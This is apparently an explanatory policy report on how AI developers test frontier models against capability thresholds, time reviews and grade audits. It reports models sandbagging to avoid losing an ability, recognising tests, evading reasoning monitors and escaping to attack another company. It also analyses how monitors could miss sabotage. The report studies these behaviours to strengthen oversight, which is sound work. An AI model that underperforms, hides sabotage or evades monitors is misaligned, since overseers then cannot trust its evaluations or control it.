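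Testers begin by choosing tasks. For AI research these might include repairing a failed training run, making code run faster or reproducing a published result, all of which a computer can score. Choosing a promising research question is harder to score because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was right. A test built only from tasks a computer can score may therefore overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do.

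In the next step, elicitation, testers give the model suitable tools, scaffolding and enough computing time, and they may use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The results depend heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tester who allows one attempt would therefore report 10%, even though a hacker who can make 20 attempts and see which one worked would succeed 88% of the time.

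In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing before answering. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities.

Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may try far harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so its tests need to allow for that. But the company does not expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use its models for AI research, so there it may rely partly on records of how much the models have sped up its own work.

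A score means little until testers compare it with what people can do. They can time skilled engineers on the same tasks, as METR does, or give researchers similar projects with and without the model. For a weapons threshold, the useful comparison is between novices who have the model and novices who have only the internet. Comparisons for AI research get harder as researchers use AI more. OpenAI uses a 2024 baseline, and Anthropic uses the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. These baselines get older every year, and researchers who use AI all day can no longer easily say how long their work would take without it.

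Test scores also have a margin of error. Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 tasks, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), about 7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 46% to 74%. If the early-warning threshold is 70%, this test cannot show whether the model has reached it. With 200 tasks, the same score would have a range of 53–67%, which is below the threshold. But adding tasks of the same kind reduces only the error due to chance, and does not make up for an important part of the job that the set leaves out.

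The last step is judgement, and a lot can depend on it, as OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. After more tests, it decided that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI describes a model at this level as able to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to attack them on its own, given suitable tools and access. People still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be.

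Experts had already disagreed about this after the Hugging Face break-in. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that a model that exploited an unknown flaw, escaped to the internet and attacked another company should count as Critical, or else OpenAI should explain how the threshold works. Fortune (2026) also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the operating system. Everyone knew what the model had done, so another test score would not have resolved the disagreement.

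In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold it then used, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement, because the developer does the safety work without first having to settle whether the model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders may also read the evidence differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July 2026 had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

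### What undermines the measurement

During capability training of OpenAI's o3, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to over 20%. This training was meant to make the model better at its tasks, so developers may unintentionally produce models that recognise tests.

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without mentioning it, and that people should assume future Astra models will always know when someone is testing them. This goes further than the results OpenAI reported, but if models can recognise tests without saying so, counting the times they mention it will underestimate how often they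 do.

Recognising a test does not always change how a model performs. A model may notice that a programming problem is artificial and still solve it as well as it can. Recognition is likely to matter more in tests of behaviour, where a model can act more carefully than usual. In capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could.

Apollo Research demonstrated sandbagging in 2024. It gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems, along with documents about what would happen if the model did well. When the documents gave the model a reason to do well, it got 99% right. When they stated that a high score would lead developers to remove its mathematical ability, it got 34% right. The experiment shows that a model can score far below its real ability without anyone training it to do so. The researchers arranged the situation to give the model a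 motive, so the result does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

Testers can check whether a test understated a model's ability by briefly training the model on correct solutions and testing it again. A sudden jump in its score suggests it already had the ability. Testers can also compare test scores with the model's performance in daily work. This is easier for AI research than for weapons, since a company uses its models for research every day and would notice if they did much better at work than in tests.

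Tests also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks, for example, but that result is compatible with quite a wide range of abilities. Even if the six were a random sample, a model that solves only 61% of such tasks would have about a 5% chance of solving all six (0.61^6). The result also doesn't show how much harder the tasks could get before the model failed.

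If a model fails an easy task that an attack would require, even after testers have tried to draw out its best performance, developers have good evidence that it cannot carry out the attack. Once a model passes, the task no longer provides that evidence, but passing doesn't show that the model can carry out the attack. Developers then need harder tasks, which take experts longer to write and people longer to attempt. Testers can use fewer of these, so the margin of error grows just as models approach the thresholds that matter most.

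### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more basic objection to developers' thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that industries such as nuclear power judge safety against levels of risk that society accepts. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI, and without them, AI companies and safety organisations have proposed their own. Khlaaf and West argue that this takes life-and-death decisions away from democratic processes, that developers have replaced established safety methods with vaguer terms, and that fear of losing an AI race lowers standards.

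The objection depends on the difference between a capability and a risk. A nuclear regulator can require that a reactor's yearly chance of a severe accident be below a stated figure. A capability threshold identifies a model that could help someone make a weapon, but it doesn't specify how likely an attack would then be or what likelihood the public should have to accept. Google DeepMind releases such a model when it judges the remaining risk "acceptable", and the company itself decides what is acceptable.

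Others have made similar but narrower criticisms. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* observes that outside evaluators contributed to OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5 on biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but not on self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the framework's latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

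Defenders of the thresholds reply that provisional ones are better than none. Governments may need years to agree on a tolerance for AI risk, and companies are releasing models now. Without a written threshold, a company would decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the results, with a launch date approaching. Publishing a threshold also lets critics check whether the company keeps to it. Wildeford could argue that OpenAI had crossed its own threshold only because OpenAI had published it. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, so provisional thresholds may help bring about the public ones that Khlaaf and West want.

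Developers have set some thresholds badly. Anthropic's 2023 policy included one for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. A year later, the company decided that reaching this threshold did not require stronger safeguards, and made it a checkpoint for further testing instead. Defenders can call this learning from experience, but critics can object that the company relaxed its own rule.

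The reply is a good argument for having thresholds, but a weaker one for letting developers set and interpret them. Anthropic largely accepts this, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

### Smaller developers and open-weight models

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies of this kind. Many other companies train capable models, but few can afford biologists, security specialists and months of testing. A smaller developer can often compare its model with one that specialists have already tested and found safe. If its model does worse on general benchmarks, it probably lacks the dangerous abilities too. This comparison is much less reliable for a specialised model, which might be mediocre at most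 things but excellent at designing proteins.

METR wrote its 2025 template for "pre-frontier" developers, whose models are not yet among the most capable. The template's heading for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers is particularly useful to them, because a company that expects to reach a tier in nine months can start arranging tests and security now. Anthropic thinks that whoever decides which developers must analyse their risks should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

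Exempting a company because it is behind the frontier works only for a while. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, a system stops being frontier once it is more than a year behind the best. But if a new model can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so two years later, when it no longer counts as frontier and smaller companies can build others like it. A capability threshold avoids this problem because it applies to what a model can do, regardless of who built it or how many better models exist.

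Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make the problem urgent because they reach similar abilities to leading closed models within months. If the developer of a closed model discovers a danger after release, it can add a filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can do none of this, and users can train the safeguards away. A test before an open release therefore has to estimate what skilled outsiders could make the model do with further training and better tools, including tools that do not exist yet.

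Open releases can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections, because its own model would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least protected model at each capability level lowers the standard for all the others, even though none has become less capable.

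## Deciding when a review must start

Once a developer has set capability thresholds, someone has to decide when to check its models against them. Charnock and colleagues compare several ways of timing outside assessments, and developers time their own tests in similar ways. These approaches differ mainly in what starts a review and who has to notice that one is due.

### Ways to time a review

A review at the developer's discretion is the easiest arrangement to set up. METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic was a one-off of this kind, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Because neither side has to commit to a long programme, such a review is a good way to try out a new method. But the developer's managers have to see a reason for a review, and Charnock and colleagues warn that managers may be more willing to commission one when they expect a favourable result. Reviewers may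 also have to negotiate a new agreement each time, which can leave long gaps between visits.

When reviews follow a calendar, anyone who knows the schedule can see if one is late. Reviewers who return every three months can also check whether the company has fixed the faults they found last time. The weakness is that the schedule doesn't depend on what the company is doing.

A developer can instead tie reviews to growth in training compute or in test scores. Its engineers can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins, so they can book the review in advance. But training compute doesn't reflect improvements the developer makes after training. Test scores reflect these improvements only if someone runs the tests and the model shows its full ability.

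A model can also become more dangerous without getting better at its tasks. Suppose a company lets a coding agent change live software without a person's approval. The agent's test scores stay the same, but mistakes that an engineer would once have caught now reach customers. Charnock and colleagues therefore count wider tool access, and changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, among the events that may invalidate an earlier assessment. The engineers who make such a change are the first to know about it, but they may think it routine, and no review will start if nobody has told them that it counts as a trigger.

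Incidents and failed safeguards are harder to overlook, at least once someone has discovered them. Gomez and colleagues give several examples of events that could justify an unscheduled audit: users find a new way around a model's refusals, logs turn out to have gaps, or managers launch a model without the required safety approval. Auditors can respond with a rapid review, but it offers only limited assurance and takes up the time of people who are already dealing with the incident. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so even a rapid review of six to eight weeks would take up roughly two-fifths to half of that time.

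For an unannounced visit, the reviewers choose the date, and the developer knows only that they may come within an agreed period. Nuclear, drug and food inspectors already work this way. Reviewers are more likely to see normal conditions, and the company has a reason to keep its controls in order all year. But a developer may need time to vet the visitors, prepare secure laptops and find staff to supervise them, and it might have to pause a training run. Unannounced visits can also miss temporary faults. If reviewers pick one day at random in a six-month period, they have only about a one-in-six chance of arriving during a fault that lasts for one month of it.

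The most thorough option is to have reviewers present continuously. In the United States, meat companies cannot slaughter animals for food without a federal inspector present, at least two resident inspectors work at each nuclear plant, and bank examiners stay on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting outside reviewers with "ongoing access". Reviewers who stay can notice changes for themselves and check whether a repair still works after the next update. They also don't have to set up each visit from scratch.

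Charnock and colleagues, who favour this option, accept that the cost would be hard to justify where systems change slowly, but they expect few such cases. They also suggest that colleagues from outside the company periodically check the reviewers' findings, because reviewers who spend years at one company may grow too close to its staff. A small team still cannot watch every model, log and permission, so it needs triggers to decide what to investigate next.

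### Compute and month triggers in company frameworks

The first safety frameworks used numbers to decide when to test. Anthropic's 2023 policy required an evaluation every time effective compute grew fourfold. Anthropic reasoned that a model could overshoot a threshold before anyone noticed, because developers train models in discrete sizes and testing one properly during training takes a lot of work. Regular tests would limit how far a model could overshoot.

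The policy also required tests after three months of improvements made outside the main training run, such as fine-tuning. Anthropic used calendar time for these because it had no measure of how much they added, according to a later version of the policy that METR quotes.

Because Anthropic's sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval, a model that only just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be at two-thirds of the threshold (4 ÷ 6). The margin was less certain in practice. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

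OpenAI chose smaller steps, promising in the original version of its Preparedness Framework to run evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aimed to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold.

These rules leave longer gaps between tests than they seem to. If a training run uses chips at a steady rate, the last doubling of compute takes up the second half of the run. In a six-month run, a doubling rule would require a test after three months and the next one at the end. A fourfold rule would allow a gap of four and a half months.

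The time between one model's review and the next depends on how fast the field is moving. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, so a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If progress went twice as fast, it would take less than four months. The main advantage of a compute trigger is that reviews come sooner when progress speeds up, without anyone having to rewrite the rule.

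Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless abandoned these numbers. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. Anthropic had completed its latest evaluations three days late and believed the extra time had improved them.

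Anthropic dropped the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It said AI was developing too quickly for the company to specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis if an important new model appears in between.

OpenAI replaced its doubling rule with a list of events. One is a change in how people can use a model that makes the existing Capabilities Report out of date. (These reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, replaced the "scorecards" of the first framework, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.)

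| Framework | Fixed interval | Events or measurements that start an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model; a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, with 30 days to publish |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Plans to release a frontier model; a substantially more capable agent, even if only staff use it; major changes such as releasing the weights; an update with unexpectedly large gains |
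| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | None | First external release of a frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Microsoft | Screening at least every six months | Screening during and after pre-training and before release; a deeper assessment if the model shows frontier capabilities |
| Naver | Every three months | A sixfold increase in performance |

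Nine of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 covered the timing or frequency of evaluations. The newer rules account for dangers that a compute trigger would miss, such as giving an old model new powers, but they are harder to check. An outsider who knew Anthropic's effective compute could have worked out when it had grown fourfold and the next test was due, whereas nobody can calculate when a model becomes "significantly more capable".

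### How long a developer can safely wait

A developer that can measure its systems' capabilities well can estimate how long it can wait before the next review. The following formula is an illustration, not an established rule.

Suppose a test puts a model's ability at *m*, and the capability threshold is *C*. The test may have understated the ability, so the developer multiplies the result by an error factor, *e*. If ability doubles every *d* months, it could reach *m* × *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. The next review takes *L* months and has to finish before ability reaches *C*. The longest safe interval between the test and the start of that review is therefore:

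*t* = *d* × log2(*C* ÷ (*m* × *e*)) − *L*

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left before the threshold. If the model is at a quarter of the threshold and the error factor is 1.5, that number is log2(4 ÷ 1.5), or about 1.4. With a doubling time of six months and a review that takes one month, the developer can wait about 7.5 months (6 × 1.415 − 1). If ability doubles every three months, it can wait only about 3.2 months. The table gives results for other starting points, with the same error factor and length of review.

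| Measured ability, as a share of the threshold | Longest wait if ability doubles every 6 months | Longest wait if ability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 13.5 months | 6.2 months |
| One-quarter | 7.5 months | 3.2 months |
| One-half | 1.5 months | About a week |
| Two-thirds | One month overdue | One month overdue |

No fixed interval suits all of these cases. An annual review would come soon enough for the model in the top row if ability doubled every six months, but much too late for the others. The results also show why a developer should shorten the interval as a model approaches the threshold, even if progress has not sped up.

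The longest wait before a review depends heavily on the doubling time. When AISI cut its estimate for cybersecurity tasks from eight months to 4.7, the longest wait for a model at a quarter of the threshold would have fallen from 10.3 months to 5.7. A cautious developer would use the shortest plausible doubling time and recalculate whenever the estimate changed.

If the developer also needs three months to install safeguards after the review, it should add them to *L*. For a model at a quarter of the threshold, the wait before the review is then 4.5 months at the slower pace and about a week at the faster one. A fixed end date for the review makes *L* predictable, but reviewers may have to stop before they have answered every question. Charnock and colleagues also describe flexible reviews, which continue until reviewers have completed agreed tests or gathered enough evidence. A developer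 using one would need to agree a maximum length before calculating a safe interval.

The formula only works if the developer measures capability on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and makes "twice as much" meaningful. Task length qualifies, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. A percentage score does not, because a model that goes from 45% to 90% on a test has not necessarily become twice as capable, and its score cannot double again.

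For an index that rises by a steady number of points, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, the developer can subtract instead of taking a logarithm. Suppose the threshold is 14 points above the model's score, the margin of error is 3.5 points, and scores rise by 14 points a year. Subtracting the margin leaves 10.5 points, which would take nine months to gain, so a one-month review should start within eight months.

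Many of the most important thresholds have no such scale. Whether a model could significantly help a novice make a weapon depends partly on expert judgement, and nobody can say how many doublings remain. Ability may also jump when a developer discovers a new training method. In these cases the formula gives a false sense of precision, and developers need a conservative calendar limit.

### When triggers fail

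Many triggers are visible only inside the company, such as a surprising result from a training run or an agent gaining access to a new system. Charnock and colleagues therefore think event-based review depends on the developer reporting events promptly and accurately. The developer and reviewers may still disagree about whether a reported event justifies a review, or how broad the review should be.

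Anthropic's rule for internal models gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from when it determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks. If that determination takes two months, the analysis may appear three months after the danger arose, without anyone breaking the rule. A stricter rule would start the clock on the day of internal deployment, a date the company would have in its own records.

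Anthropic has several arrangements that make it harder to miss or ignore a trigger. In its next risk report, the company must explain any decisions since the last report to deploy high-risk models internally, and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy to more than one person. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an outside review. These measures give more people a chance to notice a problem, but most of those people work for Anthropic. A developer could go further by automatically notifying outside reviewers of every new training run, internal deployment or change in an agent's permissions.

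Vague wording causes disputes even when everyone has the same information. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, participants disagreed about whether the policy already required a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The 2024 policy tied the assessment to six months' worth of accumulated improvements and required no further testing of a model that was not "notably more capable". A reader could take this as a deadline for every model, or only for models the company had kept improving. Participants also argued over whether one of Anthropic's published test scores marked the threshold itself or a lower warning level.

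A precisely worded trigger can still start a review at the wrong time. Magic, a company that develops coding models, promised to set up a full system of dangerous-capability tests once its models exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. Everyone can tell when that has happened, but a model might become dangerous in biology while still scoring below 50%. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping tests specified in advance, which it thought could miss emerging risks or be too cautious.

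A sensible compromise is to set a numerical threshold that always triggers a review and let a named person start one earlier. Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, required a comprehensive assessment when effective compute had grown fourfold, and it let the executive responsible for the policy order one at any time.

The rule also has to specify which earlier model the developer compares a new one with. Suppose a review is due when a model becomes twice as capable, and the developer releases five updates that are each 1.4 times as capable as the last. No single update doubles capability, but together they increase it more than fivefold (1.4^5 = 5.4). The developer should therefore compare each model with the last one that reviewers examined, not with the last release. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this by comparing new models with those whose risks the company has already analysed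 in public.

Triggers can also start unnecessary reviews. Suppose a developer checks its models every week, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. It can expect two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6). If each one starts a six-week review, the reviews will take up nearly 16 weeks of reviewers' time a year, and staff may begin to assume the next alarm is false too.

The developer could require a second, independent test to confirm the result before a review starts. If the tests run weekly and each has a 5% false alarm rate, this would reduce false alarms to about one every eight years (52 × 0.05² = 0.13 a year). But if each test catches 90% of real changes, the two together will confirm only 81%, so the share of missed changes rises from 10% to 19%. Missing a dangerous model is usually much worse than testing a harmless one twice, so requiring a second test is a poor choice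 for the highest risks.

Microsoft's two-stage procedure handles the problem better. The company first screens models with cheaper tests, then assesses any that show frontier capabilities in more depth. It can make the screening very sensitive because a false alarm leads only to more testing, not immediately to a review by a full team. The procedure still fails if the screening tests measure the wrong abilities.

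A review that follows an incident comes too late to prevent it. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could only help OpenAI prevent a repeat. Developers can reduce this problem by also starting reviews after near misses, such as a day-long monitoring outage that caused no harm. They can also start a review when someone proposes a plan. If an engineer asks to give an agent access to the open internet, reviewers can examine the request before anyone approves it.

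### A calendar minimum with triggers

The most practical remedy is to combine triggers with a maximum time between reviews. With a three-month maximum, a change that no trigger caught will go unreviewed for at most three months, and about six weeks on average. The developer cannot avoid scrutiny indefinitely by failing to report events or by arguing over the meaning of "significant". If something important happens the week after a review, a trigger brings the next one forward.

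Charnock and colleagues see this combination as a stopgap until continuous assessment is feasible. It may last for some time, since few people have the skills for these reviews. Meanwhile, triggers help direct the available reviewers to where risks have changed most.

The next full review would start on the earliest of three dates: the calendar limit, the end of the calculated safe interval, or the day a serious trigger occurs. Suppose a developer completes a full review in January and has a three-month limit. In February it gives its coding agents access to a new system, so reviewers spend a week examining that system's permissions and monitoring. The next full review should still take place in April. If the February review reset the three-month limit, a developer could postpone a full review for a year by arranging a series of small ones.

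A serious trigger may also justify more frequent audits for a time. Gomez and colleagues suggest half-yearly or quarterly audits after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or a result above a set threshold. Auditors would then check over several cycles that the fix still worked before the company further changed or deployed its models. A single follow-up audit could miss that the fix fails on the next model.

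## Matching the depth of a review to the capability level

A review that starts on time can still fail if the reviewers collect the wrong evidence. While a model is weak, they mainly need to check that it can't do serious harm. Once it can, they have to examine the safeguards around it, because repeating the same tests more often doesn't help. If the model becomes capable enough to defeat those safeguards, they also have to examine how it tends to behave.

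### From inability to trust

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, arranges three arguments in order of increasing AI power: inability, control and trustworthiness. In an inability argument, the developer claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on measures around the model, such as monitoring and limited permissions. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause great harm but claims that it would still behave well.

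Inability is the easiest of these to check. If a model can't complete the simplest steps of a cyberattack, reviewers don't need to know whether its filters work or what it would do if they failed. But developers are trying to make their models more capable, so this argument is also the first to fail.

Control arguments last longer, but they also depend on capability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why, using the example of a model that manipulates people. To test the safeguards, a red team (people who play the attacker) tries attacks the model might use. If the safeguards stop them all, the developer can conclude that they would also stop the model, as long as the model couldn't devise better attacks than the red team. The paper considers this assumption hard to justify once the model is about as capable as human experts. The developer then has to base the argument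 on the model's training and learned goals.

Reviewers may need different arguments for different harms, even for the same model. For example, a model might be unable to help with a biological weapon but able to hide a flaw in a colleague's code. Reviewers could then accept an inability argument for the weapon and ask for evidence of control over the code.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence that reviewers can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics objected that companies could follow design rules without assessing safety comprehensively.

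*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI developers could use safety cases. The developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the board or a regulator decides. Everyone treats the system as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe.

A case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a model that anyone can use through a free account:

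- The scope covers the model, its safeguards, its users and any assumptions. In the example, it allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and tools, plus some further training. If the model exceeds these margins, the developer has to write a new case.
- The objective defines "safe enough". Here the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
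- The argument connects the evidence to the objective. In the example, the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.
- The evidence includes test results, the test scripts, reports from outside red teams and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release.

Tests alone can't establish a risk as low as one in ten million. After 1,000 independent tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. The developer therefore has to explain why the tests cover the important routes to disaster and why passing them makes disaster so unlikely.

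Buhl and colleagues would also require the developer to justify its own safety framework. Showing that a model is below the developer's capability threshold wouldn't be enough, because the threshold may be in the wrong place. The developer would also have to explain why models below it are safe to deploy in the proposed way.

Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. For example, after a model fails 50 hacking tests, its developer might claim that it cannot break into a well-protected network. But the testers may have allowed too few attempts, the model may have deliberately underperformed, or criminals may have better tools than the testers did. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt unresolved and explain in the safety case why the system is safe enough anyway.

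*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve, to an argument that an AI system is unable to carry out cyberattacks. The paper accepts that even a well-supported case will typically leave some doubts, so reviewers have to decide how much each one matters.

Critics in other industries think safety cases can create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. AI developers also have less experience with them than those industries do. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) had only theoretical "sketches" to draw on for a case study of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals. Feakins wants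 AI safety cases to borrow more from aerospace, nuclear and automotive engineering.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

Even a well-argued safety case is of little use if reviewers can't check the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they support and how much the auditors have to take on trust. Auditors working at a high level could still conclude, with great confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

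| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors take on trust | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents about that system | Most of what the company tells them | They found no glaring problems in one system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the models' internals; samples of training logs; safety cases; incident records; interviews across the company | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them | They would probably notice negligence, cherry-picked results and gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examined |
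| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and computing records; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Their conclusion is very likely true, and they would detect most concealment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; hardware inspections; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Nobody has a completely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Their conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat |

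At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities but rely heavily on the company's account of everything else. They might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A reader would learn little from this about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first audits at this level.

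At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the developer's tests, look for sandbagging, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They could still miss a secret training run.

AAL-3 auditors would follow a company's major decisions as it makes them, and their pay would have to come from someone else. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical outsider would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were highest. They base AAL-4 on the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

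Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For example, a developer could count as one of the most advanced if, in the past year, it had built or released a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They do not specify when a developer should move to AAL-3.

Even AAL-2 would be a large step. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes audits at AAL-2 and above as having the most expansive scope in the existing literature. By comparison, the AEF-1 evaluation standard does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

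The illustrative cut-off has the same weakness as other rules based on distance from the frontier, because a company six months behind would remain at AAL-1 whatever its model could do. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) supports tying scrutiny to risk and calls on governments to set stronger safeguards and limits for AI research as the systems doing it become more autonomous and capable.

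### One internal model at three levels of capability

In this example, a developer uses a model for coding and experiments, and has to show that the model won't secretly damage the company's research or security. The evidence would have to change with the model's capability. The match between capability and assurance level is illustrative.

**A coding assistant.** The model writes short programs but loses track of anything that would take an engineer more than an hour. Engineers read its code and start every experiment themselves. The developer claims that the model cannot plan sabotage and hide it. To support this claim, testers give the model many attempts to plant subtle flaws in code, and engineers notice every flaw.

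The tests could miss a capability mainly because of weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full ability, or sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. The developer therefore also compares the test results with the model's daily work. An AAL-1 audit may be enough. Outside auditors can repeat the tests in a few weeks, though they have to trust the company that the version they test is the one its engineers use.

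A later model works alone for a day, editing shared code and starting experiments without asking. In the same tests, it plants some flaws that engineers miss. This disproves the claim that it cannot hide sabotage, and more testing would not change that. The developer must instead show that its safeguards would catch the model in time.

The developer must also show that the monitoring covers every place where the agent runs, detects sabotage and alerts someone who can stop it, and that the agent cannot change its own permissions or delete the logs. The developer can support these claims with access records, alarm drills and red-team attacks.

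If the monitor catches all 60 of a red team's attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The red team would need to try about 300 attacks, with all of them caught, to lower that limit to 1%. Even then, the result applies only to attacks like the ones the red team tried.

Sabotage that takes several steps is not necessarily easier to catch. If the monitor missed 5% of steps and each miss were independent, a three-step attack would escape notice about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). But the misses probably aren't independent. A trick that gets past the monitor once may well do so again, and then the chance of missing the whole attack could be close to 5%.

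An AAL-1 auditor could attack the monitor but would largely have to trust the company about where it was running. At AAL-2, auditors could interview the engineers, sample the logs and find out whether staff respond to alarms or routinely dismiss them.

**A model that runs whole research projects.** Hundreds of copies of the model now design experiments and write code faster than people can read it. The model is also better than the red team at finding weaknesses in software, so the developer can no longer claim that the red team is at least as inventive as the model. The monitor still catches every attack the red team tries, but without that claim, the test results don't show that it would catch an attack by the model.

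The developer now needs evidence that the model wouldn't attempt sabotage. It could examine what behaviour the training rewarded, test the model in situations where sabotage looks useful and safe, and search its internal activity for signs of hidden goals. Researchers could test these methods by planting hidden goals in other models and seeing whether a separate team can find them.

There are serious reasons to doubt every part of this evidence. The model may recognise the tests, further training may change it, and methods that detect planted goals may miss goals that arise naturally. The developer also has more opportunity to select favourable results, because much of the evidence comes from its own training records. Reviewers would need AAL-3 access to check these records properly.

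If the evidence isn't good enough, the developer can narrow the case. It could stop the model from changing shared code and limit its output to what people and weaker, more trusted models can check. A control argument might then work again, at least for that use. But the developer would lose much of the speed that made the model attractive, so reviewers should expect pressure to accept weaker evidence instead.

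### Methods that are not ready

The deepest reviews depend on methods that do not exist yet or have never worked at the necessary scale. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this in January 2026, when they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

Auditors can analyse the records a company gives them, but it is much harder to show that no important record is missing. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. The information needed to tell whether anything is missing may also be too secret to share.

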